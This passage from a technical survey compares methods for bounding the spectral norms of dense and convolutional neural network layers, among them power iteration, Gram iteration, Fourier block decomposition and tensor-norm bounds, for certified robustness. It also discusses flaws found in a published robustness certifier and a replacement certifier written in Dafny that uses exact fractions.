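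In floating-point arithmetic the simplest version of Lanczos behaves erratically, because vectors that should be perpendicular gradually stop being so. Martinsson and Tropp describe a remedy that makes each new vector perpendicular to all earlier ones, which adds on the order of $q^2n$ operations. For 157 steps on the large matrix, this is 0.4 billion operations times a small constant, which is negligible next to the about 550 billion operations that the matrix–vector products take.

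### Upper bounds from one pass over the entries

Two classical formulas give an upper bound on $\sigma_1$ without iteration. The Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. That sum equals the sum of the squared singular values, which includes $\sigma_1^2$, so the Frobenius norm is at least $\sigma_1$. For diag(2, 1) it is $\sqrt5$, or about 2.236.

The other bound is $\sqrt{rc}$, where $r$ and $c$ are the largest row and column sums of the absolute values of $W$'s entries. It holds because $\|W\|^2$ is an eigenvalue of $W^\top W$, and no eigenvalue of a matrix exceeds its largest row sum of absolute values, which for $W^\top W$ is at most $rc$. For diag(2, 1), the bound equals the spectral norm, 2, and is tighter than the Frobenius norm. For the earlier example with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), whose spectral norm is 6.71, the Frobenius norm is tighter, at 7.07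 compared with $\sqrt{9\times7} \approx 7.94$.

Both bounds get looser as matrices grow. In *On Upper Bounds for the Matrix Spectral Norm*, Naumov, Rakhuba and colleagues (2025) use the stable rank, $\|W\|_F^2/\|W\|^2$, to describe how much the Frobenius norm overestimates the spectral norm. The stable rank is close to 1 if one singular value dominates and equals the number of singular values if they are all the same. The Frobenius norm is larger than the spectral norm by a factor of the square root of the stable rank. For one convolutional layer they tested, the stable rank was about 220, so the Frobenius norm was about 15 times the spectral norm.

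Murray tested both formulas on networks with hidden layers 128 to 1,024 neurons wide and found that they overestimate the norm of each hidden layer by a factor of 4 to 16. Random weights would give roughly the same factor. For a square matrix with $n$ rows of independent random entries, the Frobenius norm is about $\sqrt n/2$ times the spectral norm, or 5.7 times at width 128 and 16 times at width 1,024.

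An error of this size might be tolerable in one layer, but multiplying the layers' norms compounds it. In Murray's networks the product of the norms was $10^4$ to $10^{10}$ times too large, which made every certificate useless. This error is in addition to the looseness that remains when every norm is exact.

### Gram iteration

Gram iteration starts from the Frobenius norm and removes its excess. Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, introduced it for neural networks; Friedland had noted the convergence of such a sequence for square matrices in 1991. The method repeatedly replaces a matrix by its transpose times itself:

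$$A_0=W,\qquad A_k=A_{k-1}^\top A_{k-1}.$$

After $k$ steps, the bound is the $2^k$-th root of the Frobenius norm, $\|A_k\|_F^{1/2^k}$. For diag(2, 1), the matrices are diag(2, 1), diag(4, 1) and diag(16, 1), and the bounds are

$$\sqrt5\approx2.236,\qquad \big(\sqrt{17}\big)^{1/2}\approx2.031,\qquad \big(\sqrt{257}\big)^{1/4}\approx2.001.$$

The proof that these numbers always lie above the norm is short. The singular values of $X^\top X$ are the squares of those of $X$, so $\|X^\top X\| = \|X\|^2$. Each step therefore squares the spectral norm exactly, and $\|A_k\| = \|W\|^{2^k}$. Since the Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm,

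$$\|W\|=\|A_k\|^{1/2^k}\le\|A_k\|_F^{1/2^k}.$$

This holds at every step, so we can stop at any time and still have an upper bound, provided the calculation accounts for rounding.

Writing the Frobenius norm in terms of the singular values shows why the bound converges so fast:

$$\|A_k\|_F^{1/2^k}=\sigma_1\Big(1+\sum_{i\ge2}\Big(\frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_1}\Big)^{2^{k+1}}\Big)^{1/2^{k+1}}.$$

The exponent on each ratio doubles at every Gram step. In power iteration the corresponding exponent is $4k$, so it grows by only 4 per step. Gram iteration reaches an exponent of 8,192 after 12 steps, while power iteration needs 2,048. If $\sigma_2$ is 99% of $\sigma_1$ and all other singular values are negligible, the Gram bound is within about three parts in 100 million of $\sigma_1$ after nine steps.

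If $\sigma_1=\sigma_2$, the excess still roughly halves at each step. In the worst case, all $r$ singular values are equal, and the bound after $k$ steps is too large by a factor of $r^{1/2^{k+1}}$. For the large matrix, with $r = 16{,}384$, twelve steps therefore guarantee an excess of at most 0.12%, without a random start or any knowledge of the singular values.

This convergence is faster than any linear rate and looks almost quadratic in practice, but it isn't quadratic. Quadratic convergence would require each error to be at most a constant times the square of the previous one, and Delattre shows in the 2025 thesis that this constant would have to double at every step. Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024) had earlier called the convergence quadratic in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings*.

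Any of the usual matrix norms can serve as the final norm and give a valid bound, but in the thesis's tests on 60-by-60 matrices, the bounds from the largest row sum and the largest column sum converged much more slowly than the bound from the Frobenius norm. After many steps, a single singular value dominates $A_k$, so its Frobenius norm is almost equal to its spectral norm. Its largest row or column sum can still exceed the spectral norm by a constant factor, which the repeated roots remove only gradually.

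### Keeping the numbers in range

Repeated squaring soon produces numbers outside the range of double-precision arithmetic. For diag(2, 1), the tenth product contains $2^{1024}$, which is just too large. A norm below 1 causes the opposite problem, which is more dangerous because the computed "upper bound" can fall below the true norm. If the norm is 1/2, the eleventh product contains nothing larger than $2^{-2048}$, which the computer rounds to zero, so the computed bound is also zero.

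Delattre and colleagues avoid this by dividing the matrix by its Frobenius norm before every product. They keep a running total $r$ of the logarithms, which starts at 0 and changes to $2(r+\ln\|A\|_F)$ at each step, because the product squares all earlier divisions too. After $N$ steps, the bound is

$$\|A\|_F^{1/2^N}\cdot e^{\,r/2^N}.$$

For diag(2, 1), the first division is by 2.236, which gives the product diag(0.8, 0.2) and $r = 2\ln 2.236$. The Frobenius norm of this product is 0.825, and its square root is 0.908. Multiplying by $e^{r/2} = 2.236$ restores the bound of 2.031. Without this multiplication, the result would be 0.908, less than half the true norm of 2.

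Unlike power iteration and Lanczos, Gram iteration needs the whole matrix $W$ and has to form and store every $A_k$. The other two methods only multiply vectors by $W$ and $W^\top$, so they work even when $W$ is not available as an explicit matrix, as with most convolutional layers.

### A comparison on random matrices

Delattre and colleagues compared the methods on 100 random matrices of size 2,000 × 1,000, using a full singular value decomposition as the reference. Gram iteration matched the reference to within numerical precision in fewer than 12 steps. Power iteration had not fully converged after 2,000 steps and needed up to 5,000 on some matrices. The average errors and times on one graphics processor (GPU) were as follows.

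| Method | Relative error | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Singular value decomposition | reference | 1,470 ms |
| Power iteration, 10 steps | −0.033 | 1.1 ms |
| Power iteration, 100 steps | −0.0014 | 10.3 ms |
| Power iteration, 1,000 steps | −0.0000024 | 104 ms |
| Gram iteration, 10 steps | +0.0000068 | 1.8 ms |
| Gram iteration, 12 steps | +0.000000000004 | 2.1 ms |

After 100 power steps, the estimated norm is still 0.14% too low. That error would be negligible for most purposes, but here it makes the claimed radius too large, and it compounds across layers. If the estimates for ten layers are each 3.3% too low, as they are after ten steps, their product is 28% too low and the claimed radius is 39% too large.

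Ten Gram steps on these matrices finished 57 times faster than 1,000 power steps, even though they take about 22 billion operations and the power steps take about 8 billion. A matrix–vector product uses each entry of the matrix once, so the processor spends most of its time fetching data from memory. A product of two matrices uses each fetched entry many times, and GPUs are designed for such products. The singular value decomposition took 800 times as long as ten Gram steps. It is hard to run in parallel, and Delattre notes that the GPU version in the machine-learning library PyTorch uses a divide-and-conquer algorithm that can be slow for large matrices.

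### Upper bounds that hold with a stated probability

Matrix–vector products can also give an upper bound, if we accept a small chance that it fails. Take a vector $X$ whose coordinates are independent standard normal numbers. Its component $\xi$ along the direction that $W$ stretches most is also a standard normal number, so $\|WX\|$ is at least $\|W\|\cdot|\xi|$. For a safety factor $\theta$, the quantity $\theta\|WX\|$ can fall below $\|W\|$ only if $|\xi|$ is less than $1/\theta$. The normal density is never above $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, and therefore

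$$P\big(\theta\,\|WX\|\le\|W\|\big)\le\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\,\frac1\theta.$$

This inequality appears in *Finding Structure with Randomness* by Halko, Martinsson and Tropp (2011). A failure probability of 1% requires $\theta = 80$ with a single vector. If we take the largest result from several independent vectors, their failure probabilities multiply, so ten vectors with $\theta = 8$ give a failure probability of about one in ten billion.

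The bound requires no assumptions about $W$, but it is loose. The average of $\|WX\|^2$ is $\|W\|_F^2$, so when many singular values are large, the bound is about $\theta$ times the Frobenius norm. For a matrix stored in memory, the Frobenius norm is then the better bound, and it always holds. Random vectors are more useful when the entries of $W$ are not available.

Naumov and colleagues reduce the safety factor by combining one such product with a short power iteration. Their estimator, Counterbalance, uses three matrix–vector products:

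$$\theta\,\sqrt{\Big(\frac{\|W^\top WX_1\|}{\|WX_1\|}\Big)^2+\|WX_2\|^2}.$$

The first term is accurate when one singular value dominates, and the second prevents a large underestimate when many are similar in size. For a failure probability of 1%, $\theta$ is 3.00, compared with 3.70 for the largest of three independent products. At a failure probability of 5%, in tests on matrices scaled to have norm 1, Counterbalance had an average error of 1.0 for a matrix with one dominant singular value and 26 for the convolutional layer with stable rank 220, compared with 2.0 and 37 for three independent products. Its bound for the convolutional layer is therefore about 27, which is still worse than the Frobenius norm of about 15.

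More products help a great deal. The matrix $(W^\top W)^k$ has norm $\|W\|^{2k}$, so we can apply Halko, Martinsson and Tropp's inequality to it and take a root:

$$\|W\|\le\big(\theta\,\|(W^\top W)^kX\|\big)^{1/(2k)}\quad\text{with probability at least }1-\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\,\tfrac1\theta.$$

This is power iteration from a random start with a different final formula. The root now reduces the safety factor $\theta$ as well. For a failure probability of one in a million, $\theta$ is about 800,000, but after 1,000 steps its 2,000th root is only 1.007. The length of the random vector, about 128 for the large example, adds another 0.24%. The bound is at most about 0.9% too high for any matrix of this size.

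Another way is to bound the chance that an ordinary estimate is too low by more than a chosen fraction, and enlarge the estimate accordingly. Kuczyński and Woźniakowski proved such bounds, and *Randomized block Krylov methods for approximating extreme eigenvalues* (2021) gives a simpler proof for a version of Lanczos that starts from several random vectors. Martinsson and Tropp point out that such block methods are much more likely to succeed and may take little more time on modern hardware, where one pass over the matrix can be used for all the vectors.

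A certificate based on these bounds holds with high probability rather than with certainty. The risk is easy to control because it arises once per matrix, not once per input. With 1,000 matrices and a failure probability of one in a million each, the chance that any of the bounds is too low is at most one in a thousand. This probability is over the random draw of $X$, so it does not apply if someone who knows $X$ in advance chooses the weights.

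### What a very large matrix costs

For the 16,384 × 53,248 matrix, one power step takes about 3.5 billion operations, because multiplying by $W$ and by $W^\top$ each takes one multiplication and one addition for each of the 872 million entries. The first Gram product takes about 29 trillion operations, as many as 8,000 power steps.

The 29 trillion operations are for forming the smaller product, $WW^\top$, which has 16,384 rows and columns. Each later product takes about 9 trillion. Murray notes that Gram iteration can start from either $W^\top W$ or $WW^\top$, since $W$ and its transpose have the same norm. Starting from $W^\top W$ would raise the first product to 93 trillion operations and each later one to about 300 trillion. For a 512 × 3,072 layer, starting from the smaller product reduced Murray's computation from minutes to seconds.

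| Method | Operations | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | 1.7 billion | above, up to 128 times too high |
| Lanczos, 157 steps | 0.55 trillion | below, by less than 1% on average |
| Power iteration, 847 steps | 3.0 trillion | below, by less than 1% on average |
| Power iteration with random upper bound, 1,000 steps | 3.5 trillion | above by at most 0.9%, except with probability one in a million |
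| Gram iteration, 12 steps | 125 trillion | above by at most 0.12% |

Gram iteration takes by far the most operations, but the difference in time is much smaller. On a GPU that performs 20 trillion operations per second and reads 2 trillion bytes per second from memory, which is modest for a data-centre chip, twelve Gram steps take about 6 seconds. A power step takes 3.5 milliseconds because it has to read the 3.5-gigabyte matrix twice, although the arithmetic alone would take only 0.17 milliseconds. The 847 power steps thus take about 3 seconds. Gram iteration performs 42 times as many operations as power iteration in about twice the time and, unlike power iteration, gives a guaranteed upper bound.

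Computing the norms of 400 matrices of this size would take about 42 minutes on one such chip, and the matrices can be divided among several chips. For a finished network with dense layers, this is done only once and requires negligible computation compared with training. The computation becomes significant only if training requires new norms after every weight update.

A laptop is enough for smaller networks. Murray ran twelve Gram steps on every layer of six image and tabular classifiers, which took 5.5 to 192 seconds per network without a GPU. Most of this time was probably not spent on the matrix products, because doubling the width multiplied the total time by about four, whereas the time for the products alone would have grown eightfold. The fourfold growth matches the exact arithmetic that Murray uses to track rounding errors, since the time for that arithmetic grows with the square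 of the width.

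## Why are convolutional layers harder?

Apart from its bias, a convolutional layer is linear, so its Lipschitz constant is again the spectral norm of a matrix. This norm is harder to compute because the matrix is so large. A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, called channels, and later layers often have 64 to 512 channels. To compute the output value at one position, the layer takes a small patch around that position in every input channel, multiplies each value by a weight and adds the results. It uses the same weights, called the kernel, at every position.

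A modest convolutional layer with 64 input channels, 64 output channels and 3×3 patches has 64 × 64 × 9 = 36,864 kernel weights. On a 32×32 image, the input and the output each have 64 × 1,024 = 65,536 values, so the matrix that maps one to the other is 65,536 × 65,536. Stored in full, its 4.3 billion entries would take up 17 gigabytes in single precision, although no row has more than 576 nonzero entries. A full singular value decomposition would need on the order of 280 trillion operations.

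A one-dimensional layer with a single channel shows the pattern. Let a kernel $(p, q, r)$ slide along four values. At both ends it reaches past the edge, and the layer needs a rule for the missing values. Zero padding, which most networks use, sets them to 0. Circular padding wraps around and takes them from the opposite end. The two matrices are

$$\begin{pmatrix}q&r&0&0\\p&q&r&0\\0&p&q&r\\0&0&p&q\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}q&r&0&p\\p&q&r&0\\0&p&q&r\\r&0&p&q\end{pmatrix}.$$

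They differ only in two corners, but those corners decide which methods are exact.

Power iteration doesn't require writing out the matrix, because the network's own convolution routines can compute the products with $W$ and $W^\top$. Ryu and colleagues adapted it to convolutions in 2019. One step on the example layer takes about 75 million multiplications, compared with 8.6 billion for the full matrix. The method handles any padding and gives good reference values, but its estimates still approach the norm from below.

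### Why the reshaped kernel is not enough

Spectral normalisation, which Miyato and colleagues introduced in 2018 to stabilise the training of image generators, reshapes the kernel into a matrix with one row per output channel, here 64 × 576, and uses that matrix's norm in place of the layer's. The reshaped matrix maps one input patch to the 64 output values at one position, so it is a submatrix of the layer's full matrix. A submatrix never has a larger norm than the full matrix. Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba (2024) use this fact in *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* to prove that the reshaped kernel's norm is a lower bound on the layer's norm.

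The reshaped matrix usually has a smaller norm than the layer because patches overlap. For a 3×3 kernel, each input value belongs to nine patches, so changing it affects nine output positions, and the reshaped matrix describes only one of them. For the one-dimensional kernel (1, 1, 1), the reshaped matrix is a single row with norm $\sqrt3$, or about 1.73. With circular padding, the layer triples any input whose values are all equal, so its norm is 3. For a 3×3 kernel of ones, the reshaped matrix has norm 3 and the layer has norm 9, which is the largest possible ratio for kernels of that size.

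The gap is smaller for random kernels. For a layer with 64 channels and independent standard normal weights, random-matrix theory gives a reshaped-kernel norm of about $\sqrt{64}+\sqrt{576} = 32$, while Grishina and colleagues measured a true norm of 49.4 on a 32×32 image. Over ten such layers, the product of the reshaped norms would be about 76 times smaller than the product of the true norms. Such an underestimate may be harmless when the aim is stable training, but it can make a certificate false.

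### Splitting the matrix by frequency

With circular padding there is an exact method. Start with one channel and $n$ values, and feed the layer a wave $x_t = e^{2\pi i ft/n}$ that completes $f$ whole cycles around the circle. Shifting this wave by one position just multiplies it by a complex number of absolute value 1. The layer adds up shifted copies of its input, weighted by the kernel's entries $K_0, K_1, \dots$, so its output is the same wave multiplied by a number whose absolute value is that of

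$$\lambda_f=\sum_j K_j\,e^{2\pi i fj/n}.$$

The $n$ waves are perpendicular and every input is a combination of them, so the layer's norm is the largest $|\lambda_f|$. For the kernel (1, 1, 1) on four values, the absolute values are 3, 1, 1 and 1, so the norm is again 3.

With many channels, the layer mixes waves of the same frequency across channels but never mixes different frequencies. In two dimensions, write $K_{ab}$ for the 64×64 matrix of weights at position $(a,b)$ of the kernel. At frequency $(f,g)$ the layer multiplies the 64 input amplitudes by the block

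$$D_{f,g}=\sum_{a,b}K_{ab}\,e^{2\pi i(fa+gb)/n},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \|W\|=\max_{f,g}\|D_{f,g}\|.$$

A 32×32 image has 1,024 frequencies, so the 65,536 × 65,536 matrix splits into 1,024 blocks of 64 × 64. Sedghi, Gupta and Long published a method in 2019 that computes the singular value decomposition of each block, which takes about a million times fewer operations than decomposing the whole matrix. We can nearly halve the work because the weights are real, which gives the blocks for opposite frequencies equal norms. Four frequencies are their own opposites, so we need to decompose only 514 blocks.

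In 2023, Delattre and colleagues replaced the decompositions with Gram iteration, which a GPU can run on all blocks at once. The largest of the blocks' upper bounds is an upper bound on the layer's norm. For the first 3×3 layer of a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, both methods gave a norm of 6.00. On an NVIDIA RTX A6000, the decompositions took 7.5 seconds and Gram iteration took 1.4 milliseconds.

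### Zero padding

Zero padding cuts a wave off at the edge of the image. Output values near the border lack some of their terms, so the output is no longer a multiple of the input wave, and the frequencies mix. For the filter (1, 1, 1) on four values, zero padding lowers the norm from 3 to 2.62.

The circular norm can be smaller than the norm with zero padding. The kernel (−1, 1, −1) amplifies inputs with alternating signs most. On a circle of five positions, two neighbors must have equal signs, and the circular norm is only 2.62. With zero padding the two ends are not neighbors, so the signs can alternate throughout, and the norm is 2.73. This also happens in trained networks. For a ResNet18 layer with 128 channels, Delattre and colleagues report a circular norm of 4.39, while power iteration with zero padding gives 4.41. Power iteration cannot overestimate the norm, so 4.39 is not a valid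 bound for that layer. This contradicts their statement that the circular bound for ResNet18 is always above the reference value for zero padding.

Adding a sixth, empty position to the circle of five solves the problem. The weights that wrap around now connect the ends of the image only to the empty position. Deleting the sixth row and column of the circular matrix leaves exactly the zero-padded matrix, so its norm cannot exceed the circular norm on six positions, which is 3. In general, for a kernel of odd width $k$, enlarging the image by $(k-1)/2$ positions in each dimension is enough. The example layer needs a 33×33 circular grid, with 1,089 blocks instead of 1,024.

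Delattre and colleagues proposed a different correction in 2024. They keep the image size and multiply the circular bound by a factor slightly above 1, which is not needed when the circle is enlarged. The factor depends on the size of the image and the kernel and on the number of Gram steps. They also use it to bound the norm on a large image from a computation on a smaller one, but the bound given by the printed formula can then be too low. For example, the outer product of (−1, 1, −1) with itself is a 3×3 kernel whose circular norm is 6.85 on a 5×5 image and 9 on a 6×6 image. The formula, applied to the 5×5 image before the first Gram product, gives an upper bound of only 8.85 for the 6×6 image.

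### Gram iteration on the kernel

The same 2024 paper also avoids the Fourier transform. On an infinite image, $W^\top W$ is again a convolution, and we get its kernel by sliding the original kernel over itself and adding up the products at each position. We can therefore run Gram iteration on the kernel without forming the large matrix.

With one channel, the sum of the absolute values of a kernel's weights is an upper bound on the convolution's norm. For the kernel (1, 1, −1), for example, this bound is 3. One step turns the kernel into (−1, 0, 3, 0, −1), whose absolute values sum to 5. The new bound is the square root of 5, about 2.24, which is exactly the norm on an endless image. With many channels, each step also sums over the output channels, and the final formula takes the largest sum of absolute values over all channels. The matrix of a zero-padded layer on any finite image is a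 submatrix of the one for an endless image, so the bound holds for every image size.

But the kernel grows with each step, from width 3 to 5, 9, 17 and so on. After six steps it is 129 wide, and for 64 channels it contains 68 million numbers. The bound can also be loose because taking absolute values ignores cancellation between weights, as Delattre notes in the 2025 thesis.

Delattre and colleagues tested Gram iteration on random 3×3 kernels and 32×32 images. They used at most 32 channels so that the full matrix would fit in memory and they could compute its norm directly. Six Gram steps on the kernel gave a more accurate estimate than the other methods they tried. Power iteration still gave values below the true norm after a hundred steps.

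### Bounds that do not depend on the image

The reshaped kernel $R$ also gives an upper bound. Each block $D_{f,g}$ equals $R$ times a tall matrix that stacks nine copies of the identity, each multiplied by a complex number of absolute value 1. The tall matrix has norm $\sqrt9 = 3$, so $\|D_{f,g}\| \le 3\|R\|$. This holds for every frequency, including those that don't fit the image exactly, so the bound covers all image sizes and both kinds of padding.

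Singla and Feizi's "fantastic four" bound applies this idea to four matrices made by reshaping the kernel. In the example, two of the matrices are 64 × 576 (one has a row per output channel, the other a row per input channel) and two are 192 × 192. For a kernel of height $h$ and width $w$, the bound is $\sqrt{hw}$ times the smallest of their four spectral norms.

Grishina and colleagues tighten it by leaving the kernel as a four-dimensional array. Its tensor norm is

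$$\|K\|_\sigma=\max\Big|\sum_{o,c,a,b}K_{ocab}\,u_o\,v_c\,x_a\,y_b\Big|,$$

where the maximum runs over complex vectors $u, v, x, y$ of length 1. They prove that

$$\|K\|_\sigma\le\|W\|\le\sqrt{hw}\,\|K\|_\sigma.$$

The upper bound holds because the complex factors in a block are products of a vertical and a horizontal wave. These waves, divided by $\sqrt h$ and $\sqrt w$, are one possible choice of $x$ and $y$. The tensor bound is never larger than the four-reshapings bound, because a reshaped matrix can also be multiplied by vectors that don't factor in this way.

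To find the maximum, the algorithm updates one vector at a time with the other three fixed. A round of four updates takes about 150,000 multiplications for the example layer, 500 times fewer than one power step through the convolution. But the result approaches the tensor norm from below, so the computed value may not be an upper bound, even though the formula is. The search can also stop at a local maximum, so Grishina and colleagues recommend several restarts.

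The vectors must also be complex, even though the kernel is real. In one example with a 2×2 kernel and two input and two output channels, real vectors give a bound of 4, but the layer's true norm on a 4×4 circular image is 8.

The four reshapings are safer for a certificate because we can apply Gram iteration to each small matrix. The usual implementation uses power iteration instead, and in Delattre and colleagues' tests it returned 2.03 for a ResNet18 layer with a norm of 2.05.

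The tensor bound is clearly tighter than the bound from the four reshapings. On random 3×3 kernels with 64 channels, the true norm was 49.4, the tensor bound 51.5 and the reshaping bound 81.3. On random 7×7 kernels with 512 channels, the true norm was 315, the tensor bound 326 and the reshaping bound 834. The tensor bound's advantage is smaller on trained kernels. Across the thirteen 3×3 layers of a trained ResNet18 that compute an output at every position, the tensor bound was 1% to 43% too high and the reshaping bound 12% to 56%. The product over the thirteen layers was too high by a factor of 6 with the tensor bound and 29 with the reshaping bound.

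### Stride

Many networks shrink the image by computing outputs only at every second position, which is called a stride of 2. Skipping outputs deletes rows of the matrix, so the norm without the stride is still a valid upper bound, but it can be much too large. For the first layer of ResNet18, which has 7×7 patches and stride 2, Delattre and colleagues report a norm of 15.9 without the stride, while Grishina and colleagues report 8.2 with it.

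One way to account for a stride of 2 is to split the image into four interleaved images, one for each combination of odd and even rows and columns, and treat them as extra channels. A 3×3 convolution with 64 input channels and stride 2 then becomes a 2×2 convolution with 256 input channels and stride 1 on an image half as wide and high, so all the methods above apply. For the first layer of ResNet18, the tensor bound becomes 14.9, still 1.8 times the true norm, partly because the 7×7 kernel must be padded with zeros before it can be split. If the stride equals the width of the kernel, the patches don't overlap, and the norm of the reshaped kernel equals the norm of the layer.

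### Accuracy and running time for whole networks

Delattre and colleagues computed Lipschitz bounds for several networks trained on ImageNet, changing only the method for the convolutional layers. The table shows each bound divided by the one from 100 steps of power iteration with zero padding, along with the total time on one RTX A6000. The closed formula is Araujo and colleagues' 2021 bound, which is accurate only for layers with a single input or output channel.

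| Method | VGG16 | ResNet18 | ResNet152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power iteration through the convolution | 1 (0.64 s) | 1 (0.71 s) | 1 (3.0 s) |
| Fourier blocks, singular value decomposition | 1.14 (525 s) | 1.47 (185 s) | 1.92 (725 s) |
| Fourier blocks, 7 Gram steps | 1.14 (0.10 s) | 1.47 (0.04 s) | 1.92 (0.26 s) |
| Four reshapings, 50 power steps | 24 (0.47 s) | 88 (0.50 s) | 84,000 (2.1 s) |
| Closed formula | 5 × 10⁹ (0.03 s) | 3 × 10¹⁰ (0.04 s) | 3 × 10⁹⁶ (0.12 s) |

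The large factors come from small errors in each layer, which multiply. ResNet18 has 20 convolutional layers, so overestimating each layer's norm by 25% would make the product of the norms about 87 times too large. The value of 84,000 is a rough average, because the results for ResNet152 varied widely between runs. Gram iteration on the blocks is the fastest of the accurate methods and the only one of them that approaches the blocks' norms from above. However, its Fourier blocks assume circular padding, and these networks use zero padding, so a certificate would need the blocks for the slightly larger circle.

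The ranking can change if the norms have to be computed after every training update. Delattre and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on the layers' norms. One pass through the training data took 11.4 seconds without the penalty. With the penalty, it took 31.9 seconds using Gram iteration on the blocks, 38.4 using the four reshapings, 95 using power iteration through the convolution and 6,750 using singular value decompositions.

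The tensor norm adds far less time, because the kernel changes little between training steps and the algorithm can start from its previous vectors. When Grishina and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 with one round of the algorithm's updates per training step, the tensor norm raised the time per pass from 141.0 to 143.6 seconds. Gram iteration on the blocks ran out of memory in the same test. Much of that memory goes into storing intermediate results for the gradient. In Delattre and colleagues' measurements, an explicit formula for the gradient reduced memory use from 9.8 to 4.3 gigabytes for ResNet18 on 224×224 images.

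### Layers with a norm that can be read off

Another option is to choose layers whose norm is easy to compute. In a circulant matrix, such as the second one at the start of this section, each row is the previous row shifted by one place, with wrap-around. Margaryan and Hamelryck (2026), in *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors*, replace dense matrices with circulant ones and store the Fourier coefficients $\lambda_f$ as the trainable weights. The spectral norm is then the largest absolute value among these coefficients. A 784 × 784 circulant layer has 784 free parameters instead of 614,656, and its norm can be found by comparing 393 coefficients. The norm needs no correction for padding because the wrap-around is part of the layer's definition. The version for images with several channels still has one small block per frequency, whose norm has to be computed as before.

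Using circulant matrices, which have fewer free parameters than dense ones, does not always reduce accuracy. Margaryan and Hamelryck replaced the square weight matrices with circulant ones in a small vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. This cut the number of parameters from 1.21 to 0.81 million, and accuracy rose from 68.5% to 71.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 30.7% to 34.4% on Tiny ImageNet. These accuracies are low for both datasets, and the circulant network began to overfit later than the dense one, so the gain may come from having fewer parameters to overfit with. The result is therefore weak evidence about large, well-trained networks.

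Margaryan and Hamelryck also compared circulant and dense layers as the final part of a CIFAR-10 classifier, on top of a fixed network that turns each image into 2,048 features. Both versions reached 97.1% accuracy, but the circulant one had a much smaller Lipschitz bound and larger certified radii. These radii apply to changes in the features, not in the image, and the paper presents them as diagnostics rather than guarantees of robustness.

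## Can the computed norm be trusted in a proof?

A certificate needs an upper bound on every layer's norm, but power iteration approaches each norm from below, and its errors compound across layers. If each estimate is 1% too low in a 50-layer network, the product of the estimates is $0.99^{50}$, or about 0.605, times the product of the true norms, and the claimed radius is about 1.65 times the radius computed from the true norms.

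Such a certificate may still be true, because the product of the exact norms is usually well above the network's Lipschitz constant, which leaves room for error. But a certificate that relies on this room for error isn't a proof, and the room is smallest in networks trained to make the norm product tight, which are the ones with useful certified radii.

### How many power steps are enough?

Prach (2025), in *How Many Power Iteration Steps do 1-Lipschitz Networks Need?*, constructs matrices with one singular value of 1 and all the others slightly smaller, so power iteration converges slowly and underestimates the norm for many steps. Prach considers a 27-layer network with $2^{16}$ inputs per layer, a size typical of the early convolutional layers of an image classifier. Getting the whole network's bound within 1% requires an error below 0.037% in each layer, which can take more than 10,000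 steps per layer. Getting within 10% can take 1,000.

These matrices are close to the worst case. Prach also proves an upper limit on the number of steps, which is about 16,000 for a typical random start and the 1% target. All these counts are for the largest eigenvalue of $W^\top W$. The spectral norm is its square root and has half the relative error, so about half as many steps are enough for the norm.

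Training could make such matrices common. Penalising the estimated norm during training reduces how much the matrix stretches the vector that power iteration has currently found, but the stretch in directions the estimate misses can keep growing. Prach therefore thinks hard cases are likely in trained networks, but the experiments use only the constructed matrices. They also start power iteration from a fresh random vector, whereas training code often keeps its vector from one weight update to the next. The probability bounds for random starts don't apply to a vector kept this way, because it has influenced the weights.

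### False certificates from a published certifier

Programming errors can make the estimates far worse than slow convergence does. Tobler and colleagues found three flaws in the software Leino and colleagues published for their certification method.

The most serious flaw was in the software's power iteration. To avoid dividing by zero when rescaling the vector to length 1, the software added $10^{-9}$ to the vector's length. This makes almost no difference for ordinary weights, but in a layer with very small weights the added number can be larger than the length. The rescaled vector is then too short, and the estimated norm is too low. For a layer with a single weight of $10^{-5}$, one step multiplies the vector's length by $10^{-10}$, and rescaling gives a length of about 0.09 instead of 1. The software's final estimate was 6% below the true norm.

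The error can be much larger. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST classifier, not trained for robustness, and gave it weights that triggered the flaw. The software reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58. They then found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images, so at most 13.2% of the 10,000 test images can be robust at this radius. Someone could use the flaw to publish a model with an inflated robustness score, and anyone who checked it with the same software would get the same score.

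Another flaw, unrelated to norms, was that the software skipped every class whose score equalled the highest score when it compared the winning class with the others. If all scores were equal, it had no classes left to compare and certified the input at any radius, even though such an input lies exactly on the boundary between classes. Tobler and colleagues confirmed that such inputs exist for their MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 models.

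The remaining flaw came from rounding. For a toy network with weights of about $10^{-38}$, close to the smallest numbers that 32-bit arithmetic handles at full precision, the software computed a Lipschitz bound of zero. The certified radius is calculated by dividing by this bound, so every input has an infinite certified radius.

### Norms in exact fractions

To rule out all three flaws, Tobler and colleagues wrote a new certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer states what each piece of code must guarantee, and the verifier accepts the code only if it can prove the guarantee. The new certifier uses Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above, and calculates with exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers.

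Exact fractions create a problem of their own. Each Gram step multiplies entries together, which roughly doubles the number of digits, so twelve steps would make every number about 4,000 times as long. The certifier therefore divides each product by its Frobenius norm and cuts the entries off after 16 decimal places. Cutting digits off can lower the norm, so the certifier keeps track of what it removes. Let $r$ be the Frobenius norm of $M^\top M$, $T$ the shortened version of $M^\top M/r$, and $E$ the part that was cut off. The norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms, so

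$$\|M\|\le\sqrt{r\,\big(\|T\|+\|E\|_F\big)}.$$

The matrix diag(2, 1), whose norm is 2, shows why the correction matters. One Gram step gives diag(4, 1), and dividing by $r = 4.123$ gives about diag(0.970, 0.243). Keeping only one decimal place leaves diag(0.9, 0.2). Without the correction, the bound would be 1.95, below the true norm. The removed part has a Frobenius norm of 0.082, and including it raises the bound to 2.03.

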